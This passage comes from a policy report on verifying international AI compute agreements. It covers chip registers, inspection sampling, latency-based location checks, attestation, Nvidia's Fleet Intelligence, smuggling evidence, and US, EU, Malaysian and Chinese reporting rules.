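Inspectors also have to draw the sample from the whole register. Suppose each of the 20 addresses has 5,000 chips and all 1,000 absent ones belong to the same address. Inspectors who visit five addresses at random have one chance in four of going to the right one, no matter how many chips they check at each. A sample of 300 from the whole register would mean about 15 checks at every address, which is practical for 20 large data centres. If the same 100,000 chips were in clusters of 16, travel and access would limit inspectors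 more than the number of chips to check, because they would have to visit more than 290 different addresses. The US–Soviet and US–Russian missile treaties allowed at most 28 inspections a year.

The 95 per cent figure assumes that the 1,000 chips are still missing when the inspectors arrive and that the operator has no influence over which entries they check. Advance notice of a visit weakens the first assumption, because an operator with several weeks' warning has time to return the missing chips. The sample then shows what was in the building on inspection day but little about the rest of the year. Telling the operator in advance which serial numbers will be checked would weaken the second assumption. Inspectors can reduce these problems by announcing visits late, drawing the serial numbers only once they are inside, and leaving cameras in place when they go.

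Inspections would probably need some notice. A foreign team must get visas and escorts, and a military host will want time to cover things the agreement doesn't entitle the visitors to see. Even the IAEA's Additional Protocol generally requires 24 hours' notice.

Inspectors also have to know that the chips they count are genuine. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that in March 2026 US prosecutors alleged that people who diverted Nvidia servers to China had also deceived inspections. No court had ruled on the allegation. It suggests that inspectors should test the chips' identity as well as count them, and the chips can partly supply that test themselves.

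### Finding a chip by the delay in its reply

Some of this work can happen remotely. A verifier's server sends a message to a chip, the chip replies, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

greatest distance = speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to reach a chip and return, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, because light travels at 300,000 kilometres per second (300,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,500). Light in glass fibre moves at about two-thirds of that speed, so the limit is 1,000 kilometres if the signal goes by cable. The chip is usually closer than that, because cables rarely run straight and the equipment along the way adds time. If the equipment took up 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the chip would be at most 600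 kilometres away, but the verifier can subtract those 4 milliseconds only if someone has measured them.

One server places the chip somewhere inside a circle around that server, and a second server narrows this down. If two servers 1,800 kilometres apart each get a reply through fibre in 10 milliseconds, the chip must be where the two circles overlap, in an area about 870 kilometres long and 200 kilometres across at its widest. More servers would shrink the area further if some of them are close to the chip.

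A server in Singapore can help check where a chip is by timing its reply. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres away, so a signal needs at least 25 milliseconds to go there and back, even at the full speed of light. A chip that answers in 10 milliseconds is therefore not in Shanghai, though it could be in Singapore, in Malaysia or on much of Sumatra. A fast reply can confirm that a chip is near a place where it is allowed to be, but a slow one only gives the verifier a reason to ask questions, because a chip in Kuala Lumpur on a congested line might take as long to answer as one in Shanghai.

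That may be good enough for export control, where the main concern is whether a chip has crossed a border. But a register needs each chip's address, and the delay would barely change if a company moved 300 chips from a commercial data centre to an army base in the same city.

Scher and Thiergart see an advantage in this lack of precision, since owners may accept a check that reveals only a chip's general location. They would build the function into new chips or into a second processor added alongside existing ones. The chip signs its reply with a private key, a secret number stored in the hardware, so that the verifier knows which chip answered. The check's reliability depends on how well that key is protected, and they expect chips to need better defences against tampering before a government could rely on it.

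Delay-based location also needs a live exchange of messages with an outside server, which is impossible for a military data centre on a network cut off from the internet. The draft treaty would rely more on automated monitoring at sensitive sites, but location may be hardest to monitor automatically at those sites.

### Proof of identity from the chip

An attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity, location or workload. Current Nvidia chips can attest to their identity and the state of their firmware, the built-in software that controls them. A verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, so that an old answer won't pass as a new one. The chip measures its firmware and signs the result with a key that traces back to Nvidia. According to a technical post Nvidia published in May 2026, its verification service then compares the measurements with reference values that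 the company recorded when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

A pass means that a genuine chip, with a known identity and unaltered firmware, answered the question. That is stronger evidence than a serial number on a label, but it doesn't show which building the chip was in. The verifier could time the signed reply to tie the chip's identity to its location. *V-GAP* (2026), a draft technical standard, combines several sources of location data with a mathematical proof that a machine is inside an approved zone. The proof doesn't reveal the machine's exact coordinates, so an armed force might accept it more readily.

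Verifying the answer currently requires trusting the manufacturer. Intel runs its own attestation service, but the service sends evidence from an Nvidia chip to Nvidia's server for checking. If China used this system to check American chips, it would be relying on a yes or no from an American company. Intel advises checking the machine's main processor together with the AI chip, because the processor manages the data going in and out.

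### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's location software could help check where a registered chip is. According to The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), an Nvidia official said in December 2025 that the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, about as precisely as other internet services can. The Chip Security Act, which the US Congress has considered, would make location checks on exported chips compulsory.

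The product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. It is mainly a tool for running data centres, and operators use it to find overheating chips, idle servers and outdated software. The operator installs a small program, the agent, on each server, and the agent sends readings to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. By default, the agent sends health data every minute, updates the inventory every hour and runs attestation once a day, according to Nvidia's *Configuration*, but the operator controls these settings.

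Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the data the agent collects, including each chip's serial number, unique identifier, power use, temperature and utilization, and the server's public internet address. The list does not include signal delay or a measured position. The two items that bear on location are the internet address, which roughly indicates where a connection reaches the public network, and the "compute zone", a label for the site. Nvidia's *Inventory* explains that the operator's agent supplies this label, so in arms control terms it is a declaration.

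Press accounts differ on how much Nvidia learns about where its chips are. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* describes software that verifies each chip's location, while Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. The technical documents help explain both accounts. Once an operator enrols a machine, its data go to Nvidia's servers, but Nvidia's *Architecture* describes this remote export as optional, and Nvidia's *Usage* explains how an operator can write the data to local files instead. The documented location data consist of a network address and a label. Nvidia's servers could perhaps time the exchange at their own end, as the official's description in December 2025 implied, but the agent does not collect that measurement.

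Fleet Intelligence can list Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but it offers attestation only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. This matters for any register of existing chips. An inspector could use the service to compare the serial numbers of 10,000 H100s with the register, but would get no signed proof from it that the chips were genuine.

For most of its first year the tool was voluntary. In early November 2026, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia would have to join to become official Nvidia partners. Nvidia went further on 30 November, a day before Congress was due to question its chief executive about chips diverted to China. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that some overseas cloud companies specialising in AI will have to use Fleet Intelligence for audits by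 the US Commerce Department, and that Nvidia will check customers' sites after delivery. Mint's *Nvidia announces expanded national security, export control compliance programs* quotes Nvidia as saying that the tool "enables customers to verify the identity and location of their products". Customers therefore supply the evidence about themselves, and the site visits provide some independent check on it.

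TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia's announcement gave neither a starting date nor a method for checking location during audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company had disclosed no penalty for providers that don't comply.

Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, which shows that routine electronic reporting is technically possible at this scale. But these are a small share of the millions of relevant chips that already existed in late 2024. Their operators also either chose to join or wanted something from Nvidia, so even a perfect record among them would reveal little about other operators.

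Another problem with using Fleet Intelligence for arms control is that Nvidia owns it. China's cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia to answer questions about possible backdoors in its chips after American politicians demanded location checks. Nvidia denies that its chips have backdoors, says that the service cannot switch chips off, and has published the agent's code so that outsiders can examine it. Open code helps a foreign government see what information leaves its data centres, but it does less to help the other side trust the information it receives.

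### Ten ways to look for violations

None of these checks can detect an unregistered chip, because inspectors draw their random sample from the register. They could find all 300 chips in place while another 100,000 unregistered chips were running elsewhere.

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe ten methods for detecting forbidden training runs or forbidden data centres. They reviewed the literature on AI and on older arms agreements, and spoke informally with experts. They sort the methods by whose cooperation each one needs.

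| Method | What verifiers would examine | Cooperation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remote sensing | Visual and heat images of buildings | None |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from insiders or local residents | None |
| Energy monitoring | Electricity use | None |
| Customs data | Movements of chips and components | None |
| Financial intelligence | Large or unusual purchases | None |
| Data-centre inspections | Size of the site and its hardware | The suspected state |
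| Chip-factory inspections | Number and design of chips produced | The state with the factory |
| AI developer inspections | Staff, documents, training records, possibly code | The suspected state |
| Chip location tracking | Signals from the chips | Hardware makers |
| Chip-based reporting | Automatic notice of forbidden use | Hardware makers |

The first five are the most useful for testing whether the register is complete, because a state that hides a data centre is unlikely to invite anyone in. But they are less independent of the suspected state than they may seem. Electricity readings are far better if the state lets others install meters, and an agreement not to interfere with satellites would make remote sensing more effective, as it did under the START treaties.

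Wasil and colleagues call their list a first step rather than a systematic survey. They give at least one way a state might evade each of the five independent methods, but report no measured detection rates. A negotiator can use the framework to see which kinds of evidence an agreement would give each side, but not to calculate the chance of finding a hidden site of a given size within a year.

### Comparing the register with production and sales

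The most direct way to test whether the register is complete is to check it against records. Inspectors at chip factories could establish how many chips a plant made, and the balance described in the previous section would show how many of those chips the register should contain. Sales and shipping records would then narrow the search for any missing chips to particular buyers.

*NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, an article on Lowyat.NET, describes a case from late 2026 in which Bloomberg reported that Blackwell hardware had turned up in a data centre in Shanghai. The server maker, Gigabyte, confirmed that it had originally shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia. The existing records identified the first buyer, but only after someone had found the servers by other means. With a register that had compulsory updates, officials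 would have expected to find those serial numbers in Malaysia and could have gone to look for them.

To do so, the officials would need the sales records. According to the same article, Malaysia's trade minister urged Nvidia to disclose which companies in the country were buying its chips, which suggests that the government did not have a full list, even though the chips were supposed to be in Malaysia. Even if a manufacturer keeps excellent records and a government has the power to search buildings, the government can't check the chips it finds against those records unless the manufacturer shares them.

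Customs data can fill some of this gap. Wasil and colleagues give the example of a surge in chip imports far above what a region's declared data centres need. Under its Blue Lantern programme, the US State Department already tracks individual arms exports by checking buyers before granting a licence, before shipment and after delivery. Banks could also flag unusual purchases of AI hardware, as American banks already flag payments that look like money laundering. In the early 2010s, one bank's report led to the discovery of an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than $100 million.

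These methods work best on large purchases, which stand out, and on chips that cross a border. They are of little use for chips that a country makes at home and sells to its own army. Verifiers would need access to the factories to check those.

### What is known about smuggled chips

Chip smuggling offers a rough test of how well existing records catch unlawful transfers, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022 and investigators have been looking for violations. Their figures measure different things.

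The non-profit C4ADS examined transactions between 2022 and 2025 and identified $13.4 million worth of advanced Nvidia processors moving along regional trade routes. That would buy about 450 H100s at $30,000 each, but the total included cheaper models, so the true number of processors was probably higher. C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore, but a purchase is not evidence of smuggling. American and Singaporean authorities have investigated Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's chief executive has said that Nvidia studied Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one".

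Court cases add larger amounts. By December 2025, the US Department of Justice had brought cases against groups that allegedly tried to move more than $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China. In the March 2026 case, prosecutors alleged that an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion in servers over 2024 and 2025, and that about $510 million worth of equipment went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. That sum would buy 17,000 H100s, or fewer if it also covered the rest of the server. These remain allegations, and the amounts may overlap with other investigations.

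Even 17,000 chips is well below the 100,000 to 1 million H100s that Scher and colleagues estimated had reached China by late 2025. The figures are compatible, since a court case covers only the chips investigators found, while an estimate is meant to include those they missed. But the estimate's range is 900,000 chips wide, and an error that large in one country would make it impossible to balance a register to within a few hundred.

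The estimates cover a period without a compulsory register, so they don't show how much smuggling would continue under one. They suggest that case-by-case investigation finds chip diversion late, often after the buyers have had months to use the chips.

### Buildings, heat and electricity

A secret data centre still needs a building, cooling and power. Commercial satellites can take images with a resolution finer than one metre, enough to identify specialised cooling units or the delivery of equipment. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared images particularly promising because they show heat, and chips produce a great deal of it. The IAEA routinely uses satellite images to evaluate what states report and to plan inspections. Private researchers can do similar work. The Open Nuclear Network used commercial images to identify new tunnelling and drilling at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site.

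Larger sites are much easier for verifiers to see. A site with 1,000 H100s draws roughly one megawatt, like many ordinary industrial buildings. A site with 100,000 draws about 100 megawatts, as much as a small city, and has substations and cooling plant to match. A cluster of 16 draws about 16 kilowatts, roughly as much as two electric showers, so satellites are unlikely to detect it.

Images also leave the purpose of a building uncertain. A hot, windowless hall might contain AI chips, a bank's servers or a bitcoin mine. An analyst who spots an undeclared hall can ask about it, but would need an inspection or a source inside to establish that its contents belonged in the register.

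Verifiers can use a site's electricity consumption to estimate how many chips it can run, as well as to locate it. A site that draws 10 megawatts can run about 10,000 H100s. Over thirty days at 40 per cent of peak speed, those chips would perform at most about 10^25 FLOP. Verifiers would compare the site's consumption with its entry in the register, using meters if the state allows them and intelligence on the grid if it does not. Economists have used a similar comparison to question China's growth figures, reasoning that a fast-growing economy should also use more energy.

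The accuracy of the conversion depends on the measurement and the assumptions about the hardware. An error of 2 per cent at a 100-megawatt site is 2 megawatts, or 2,000 chips. Newer chips do more computation with the same electricity, so a verifier who assumed that a hall full of later models contained H100s would set the upper limit too low. Wasil and colleagues accept that coarse readings may reveal only large violations and that detecting smaller ones would require more precise methods.

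### People who know

The people who order the chips, wire the buildings that house them and keep the machines running might reveal what they know. Scher and Thiergart think that whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective, and point out that these methods can test many kinds of claim, including how many chips a factory made. A technician can also explain what the machines are for, which a heat image cannot show.

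The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues cite a case in which three people reported that the bank Merrill Lynch was misusing up to $58 billion a day of its customers' money. The bank settled for $415 million, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, anonymous reporting channels and legal protection.

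The comparison is weaker for military secrets. The American regulator pays people who report a company, and the American government protects them afterwards. A technician who reports an undeclared army data centre may be accusing the government that runs the police and the courts, so they would probably need another country's help to stay safe. A determined state may also stop its staff from contacting outsiders. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular face-to-face interviews with employees as a partial remedy, but inspectors need to know who the employees are, which is easiest at sites the state has already declared.

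Intelligence agencies don't need the state to set up such a programme, and the IAEA still gets most of its leads on suspect nuclear sites from them. But an agency that shares a lead may expose its source, and a state that hears an accusation without the evidence behind it can dismiss it as politically motivated.

### Overlapping methods and small sites

Wasil and colleagues argue that several imperfect methods can combine into a good one, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up. Suppose, for illustration, that four methods fail independently and each has a 50 per cent chance of finding a hidden site within a year. The chance that all four miss it is then 0.5^4, or about 6 per cent. If each has only a 5 per cent chance, all four miss it 81 per cent of the time.

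Different detection methods are likely to miss the same small sites. A small data centre gives off less heat, uses less electricity, and needs fewer purchases and staff, so each method is less likely to detect it. Adding methods therefore helps much less than it would for a large site.

This supports Scher and Thiergart's preference for tracking chips over searching for secret buildings. Verifiers who monitor chips from the factory onwards don't have to find them again, though that wouldn't help with chips that smugglers moved earlier or that come from factories outside the agreement.

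A hidden cluster of 386 older H100s would draw roughly 400 kilowatts, about as much as a large supermarket. Satellite images and electricity readings would probably not distinguish it from the buildings around it, so the best chance of finding it would be through old sales records and the people who installed the chips.

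## What governments already require

Most of the sales records that could expose a hidden cluster belong to private companies, and officials can rely on those records only where a law requires companies to hand them over. By December 2026 several governments had such laws or were drafting them, though none is known to keep a general register of AI chips. Most of these laws are meant to control exports or make products safer, and any help in verifying promises about military AI is a side effect.

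### The American reporting duty of 2023

The closest US equivalent to a register of large computing clusters began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to make companies report training runs above 10^26 FLOP (10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data), along with who owned the finished model and how they protected it from theft. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster would also have to report its existence, location and total computing power.

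A cluster counted as large if its machines shared a data centre, had links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could together perform 10^20 operations per second. An H100 performs just under 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so a cluster needed about 50,000 of them to count as large, or about 100,000 if Commerce counted 16-bit operations. The draft treaty's register covers clusters of more than 16 H100s.

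In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that runs export controls, proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. Companies would also have reported plans to cross a threshold within six months. BIS expected the rule to affect 15 companies at most. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that helps the government secure supplies for the armed forces. BIS said it wanted to know whether American industry could provide the military with the AI it needed, so the reports were meant to support military AI. The Act's protection for confidential business information would have kept them from foreign governments.

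Another BIS proposal, from January 2024, would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained certain large models. These reports would have linked some chips to the people using them, whereas a list of owners doesn't identify users. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and BIS never finalized either proposal.

Biden's officials had issued one more rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, in their last days in office. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a licence requirement for exports of advanced AI chips to every country, with exceptions for close allies and small orders. Many other countries would have had a cap on their imports. Large data-centre companies could get a single approval for sites in many countries if they reported to BIS and kept at least 75 per cent of their controlled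 chips in the United States and certain allied countries. To enforce these limits, BIS would have needed running totals for each country and each approved company, so the rule might have produced something like a register as a by-product. But BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it eighteen months later.

### One shipment under the November 2026 rule

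The replacement addresses a gap in the older American controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips but apparently let them rent time on the same chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top chip importers, far out of proportion to their economies. BIS's interim rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", took effect on 19 November 2026.

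Suppose an exporter wants to send 2,000 H100s to a data centre in Malaysia. Shipments there now need a licence, because Malaysia is one of five countries, with Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, from which BIS considers chips especially likely to reach forbidden buyers. If the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States, the exporter needs no licence under this part of the rule but must report the shipment to BIS.

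The exporter also has to find out who will use the chips, wherever the data centre is. It needs a licence if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power to companies based in restricted countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists Macau and 24 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Foreign subsidiaries of companies based in these places also count, and so do customers from unrestricted countries that train models for a restricted company or supply models to one.

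An exporter can't avoid the licence requirement by not asking about the data centre's customers. It must obtain information about how the data centre checks them, including who owns or controls each one. If the data centre won't or can't provide this, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of a forbidden use, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

The duty continues after delivery. A data centre that rents 500 of the 2,000 chips to a Chinese company stays below the threshold, but if the company rents 300 more a year later, the data centre crosses it and needs permission, even if its present owner had no part in the original shipment. BIS treats the new rental as a transfer, even though the chips have not moved. Data centres that already served restricted companies above the threshold on 19 November have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

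### What 12 million TPP amounts to

An H100's total processing performance (TPP) follows from its peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

So a data centre can provide 757 H100s to restricted companies without reaching the threshold. This matches the figure of about 750 that The Vanguard USA (2026) takes from the technology site TechCrunch. Nvidia's newer B200 is rated at about 36,000 TPP, so roughly 330 of them are enough to reach the threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders allowed more: 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer, or about 1,700 H100s.

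The law firms describe the total differently. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) refers to access for "companies" in restricted countries, which suggests adding together the capacity used by all of them, whereas Katten writes of "a" company and advises operators to track capacity for each customer group. If three unrelated Chinese companies each rented 300 H100s, the data centre would be over the threshold if their capacity were combined, but well under it if each company were counted separately.

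Data centres that pool their computing over a network count as one site, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting a cluster between two buildings. But a company could apparently stay under it by renting 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites and using them for ten separate projects.

The threshold is far too high for the rule to cover much military work. At 40 per cent of peak speed on 16-bit numbers, 757 H100s perform 10^24 FLOP in about 38 days, far more computation than a vehicle-recognition model needs. Other American rules on military buyers might still block a particular customer. BIS gives military reasons for the rule, including weapons of mass destruction and shifts in the balance of power, but it applies the rule according to where a customer has its headquarters, so an American ally's arms maker could rent any amount of compute.

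### What BIS learns

The monthly reports on shipments to American-owned recipients in the five countries contain much of what a register needs. According to Greenberg Traurig, they include each party and its role, the headquarters of the parent companies, the destination, any end user other than the recipient, the date, and the product's name, TPP and quantity. BIS can therefore learn, for example, that an American cloud company's site in Johor received 2,000 H100s in December.

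The list doesn't include serial numbers, so an inspector who later found a suspicious H100 in Shanghai could not match it to a report. The reports also omit the chips that the site already had and those later scrapped after breaking down. In nuclear accounting terms, BIS gets most of the additions and some of the removals but no starting inventory.

The rule may also bring in some older information. BIS maintains that its controls have, since October 2023, covered rental arrangements in which a restricted company bought the chips or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It encourages companies that violated these controls to come forward. Those that do would reveal where some chips have been for the past three years, but companies have to weigh coming forward against the risk of a penalty.

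The rule may not survive in full. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside export control, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which Congress has not passed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) concludes that BIS may lack the authority for parts of the rule. A successful challenge would probably most weaken the duties on data-centre operators, which are the ones that reveal who uses the chips.

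Licensing records are also informative, but they are a poor substitute for a list of holdings. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security began to judge sales of certain chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, according to records later released by a congressional committee chairman. Tencent had approval for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000, and the Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by May, so a register based on the licences would have credited Tencent with 150,000 chips it had not received.

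### The Chip Security Act

A bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would go further by addressing where chips are after the sale. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, led it in the House, where the Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Huizenga then offered a version for the annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). That version would require the Commerce Department to ensure that every advanced AI chip sent abroad comes with a "chip security mechanism", a reliable way to verify whether anyone has diverted it.

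The mechanism need not be a device. Commerce could choose from a menu, and choose differently for different regions and companies:

- Someone audits the site or takes an inventory there periodically.
- An American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, periodically confirms that none of its chips are missing. An American company must also show that it controls their operation, repair and disposal.
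- Trusted servers estimate each chip's location from the delay in its reply.

These options would produce very different evidence. An audit provides a count that doesn't rely on the company's word, if the auditor is independent. The company's confirmation is only a declaration. The bill calls it an "attestation", but engineers use that word for a signed message from the chip itself. A timed reply can show roughly where a chip is, but not which building it is in.

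The bill would also allow, but not require, Commerce to keep something very close to a register: a record of exported chips with the location and current end user of each one. Commerce could require anyone involved in making, selling or moving the chips to supply this information. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Laiba Rehman (2026) argues that the record should be compulsory because it could later help to verify a treaty. Rehman claims no legal expertise but seems right about the record's potential. It would name each chip's user, which the draft treaty's list leaves out, and it would cover chips already abroad as well as new sales if Commerce chose to include them.

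The bill's deadlines are long. Commerce would have 210 days to report to Congress on possible mechanisms, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to finalize them. The original bill, from May 2025, allowed 180 days for the basic requirement. Within two years, Commerce would assess whether it needed stronger mechanisms, and could then take two more years to impose them. If the bill became law in December 2026, chips might not need the stronger mechanisms until the end of 2030.

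A reporting requirement became weaker between March and June 2026. The original bill required licence holders to tell BIS about chips that were in the wrong place, diverted or tampered with. The committee's version of March 2026 also required a report whenever a mechanism could not rule out that a chip had been diverted. Under Huizenga's June text, the final rule "may include" such a duty. Without these reports, BIS might never hear about a failed check, which is when a tracking system is most useful.

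The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chipmakers, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster replied that Nvidia's own staff had told him otherwise. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays what he told MIT Technology Review, that the staff answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's inquiry. Still, within weeks the company announced that some foreign cloud customers would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software.

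The industry's objection applies mainly to location checks, and less to counting stock in warehouses, which auditors have done for centuries. The June text rules out compulsory location checks that need physical changes to a chip. No one has yet tested whether any of these methods works against a deceptive customer at the scale of hundreds of thousands of chips.

Rehman raises that problem for the audits. The bill requires them to be "periodic", which doesn't mean unannounced, and an owner who knows the date can bring missing chips back for the day. Commerce could fix this by requiring audits at short notice in its regulations, which Huizenga's text doesn't forbid. It would also have to decide who counts the chips. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to need ten more employees for the bill, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031. They would write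 regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Their listed tasks don't include visits to foreign data centres, so companies or hired auditors would probably do most of those.

On 4 December 2026 the journalist Maggie Eastland reported that the last senator whose approval the bill needed had agreed to include it in the defence package. The bill was not yet law because Congress still had to pass the package, as it has done with its annual defence bill for half a century. Foster wants to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require owners to have a licence to operate advanced chips, which would be a much larger step than tracking them.

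### Malaysia's planned law

Governments that import chips have their own reasons to want a record of them. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced on 12 November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of graphics processing units (GPUs, chips such as the H100) they import. The government also wants to know each site's operator and location. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that 55 of the country's 117 approved data-centre projects were already running.

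The minister was concerned that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported them. A count of imports doesn't reveal this unless someone also counts exports, because a site that imports 2,000 GPUs and re-exports 500 still has an import count of 2,000.

Electricity readings are supposed to reveal the difference. At roughly one kilowatt per GPU, including servers and cooling, the site's consumption would fall from 2 megawatts to 1.5 when the 500 left. But it would fall by the same amount if all 2,000 stayed and customers used them less. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* warns that such variation and the absence of physical audits could undermine the plan. The minister did not say whether operators would have to report models and serial numbers, or whether anyone would inspect the sites.

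The minister later narrowed the plan so that only GPUs under US export control would have to be declared, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). That leaves out chips too slow to fall under the US limits, and possibly Chinese chips. The ministry admitted that it did not yet have details of the data center operators' customers in China. An analyst quoted in the article said that most operators had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients, and that those who only rent out space and power may not know who ultimately uses the machines.

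Malaysia's Digital Ministry expects to bring its data-centre bill to parliament in 2027. Until then, the country's main record comes from its export controls on American AI chips, which the government tightened in July 2025. That record covers chips that leave or pass through Malaysia, and only if the exporter obeys the law.

### Reports on models and electricity in Europe

The European Union's AI Act requires reports about models rather than chips. Since August 2025, developers have had to notify the European Commission within two weeks of using more than 10^25 FLOP to train a general-purpose model, or of learning that they will. The law presumes that such models carry "systemic risk", and the Commission must publish a list of the models in this class.

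The developer must also keep technical documentation that states the amount of computation and the training time, which the Commission's AI Office can request. An official can estimate how many chips the developer had by dividing the total computation by what one chip could do in that time.

A developer that reported a training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 90 days would have needed about 9,600 H100s, if each delivered 40 per cent of its peak. A chip register that listed only 4,000 for that developer would be wrong, unless the developer had rented the rest. This comparison works only for large models, and only if the developer was truthful about at least one of its compute and its chips.

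The AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The legislators reasoned that national security is a matter for the member states and that international law is better suited to regulating military AI. Because the exemption covers only exclusively military systems, a company that sells a large model to the public must report it even if an army is among the customers. A contractor that trained an equally large model for the army alone would probably not have to report it.

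The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use each year to a European database. Five hundred kilowatts is enough to run several hundred H100s, and is roughly half the one-megawatt threshold that Scher and Thiergart suggested for a register of data centres. The database doesn't record chips, but verifiers could use it to decide where to look. The directive exempts data centres that serve only defence or civil protection.

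### Filing rules in China

China's published rules on compulsory AI registration apply to services. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The regulator publishes lists of the services that have completed the process.

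These rules explicitly exclude organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so an army laboratory or a defence company has nothing to file. Commercial data-centre operators need a telecommunications licence, which lets officials identify them but doesn't show how many AI chips each one owns. The Chinese government may well have better figures that it doesn't publish, since it can ask state-owned companies directly.

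### How much of this a rival could use

The table covers the rules that were in force or under preparation in December 2026.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | What the reports contain | Military holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rule of November 2026, in force | Exporters to BIS | Parties, destination, product, TPP and quantity of certain shipments | No reports on chips that stay in the US |
| Chip Security Act, a bill | Chip companies and exporters to Commerce | Possibly the location and end user of each exported chip | Chips in the US exempt |
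| EU AI Act, in force | Model developers to the Commission | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Exclusively military systems exempt |
| EU energy reporting, in force | Data-centre operators to a European database | Energy use of each site | Sites that serve only defence exempt |
| Malaysia's planned law | Data-centre operators to the government | Electricity use and imports of US-controlled GPUs | Not announced |
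| China's filing rules, in force | Providers of public AI services to the regulator | Services and algorithms | Nothing to file without a public service |

One difficulty is sharing the records. Huizenga's text places the new record under the confidentiality provisions of American export law, which generally keep such information from the public unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. Malaysia's minister invited the American authorities to ask his government for confirmation if they needed it, but made no similar offer to China. A treaty could fairly easily change who may see the records, because the information would already exist.

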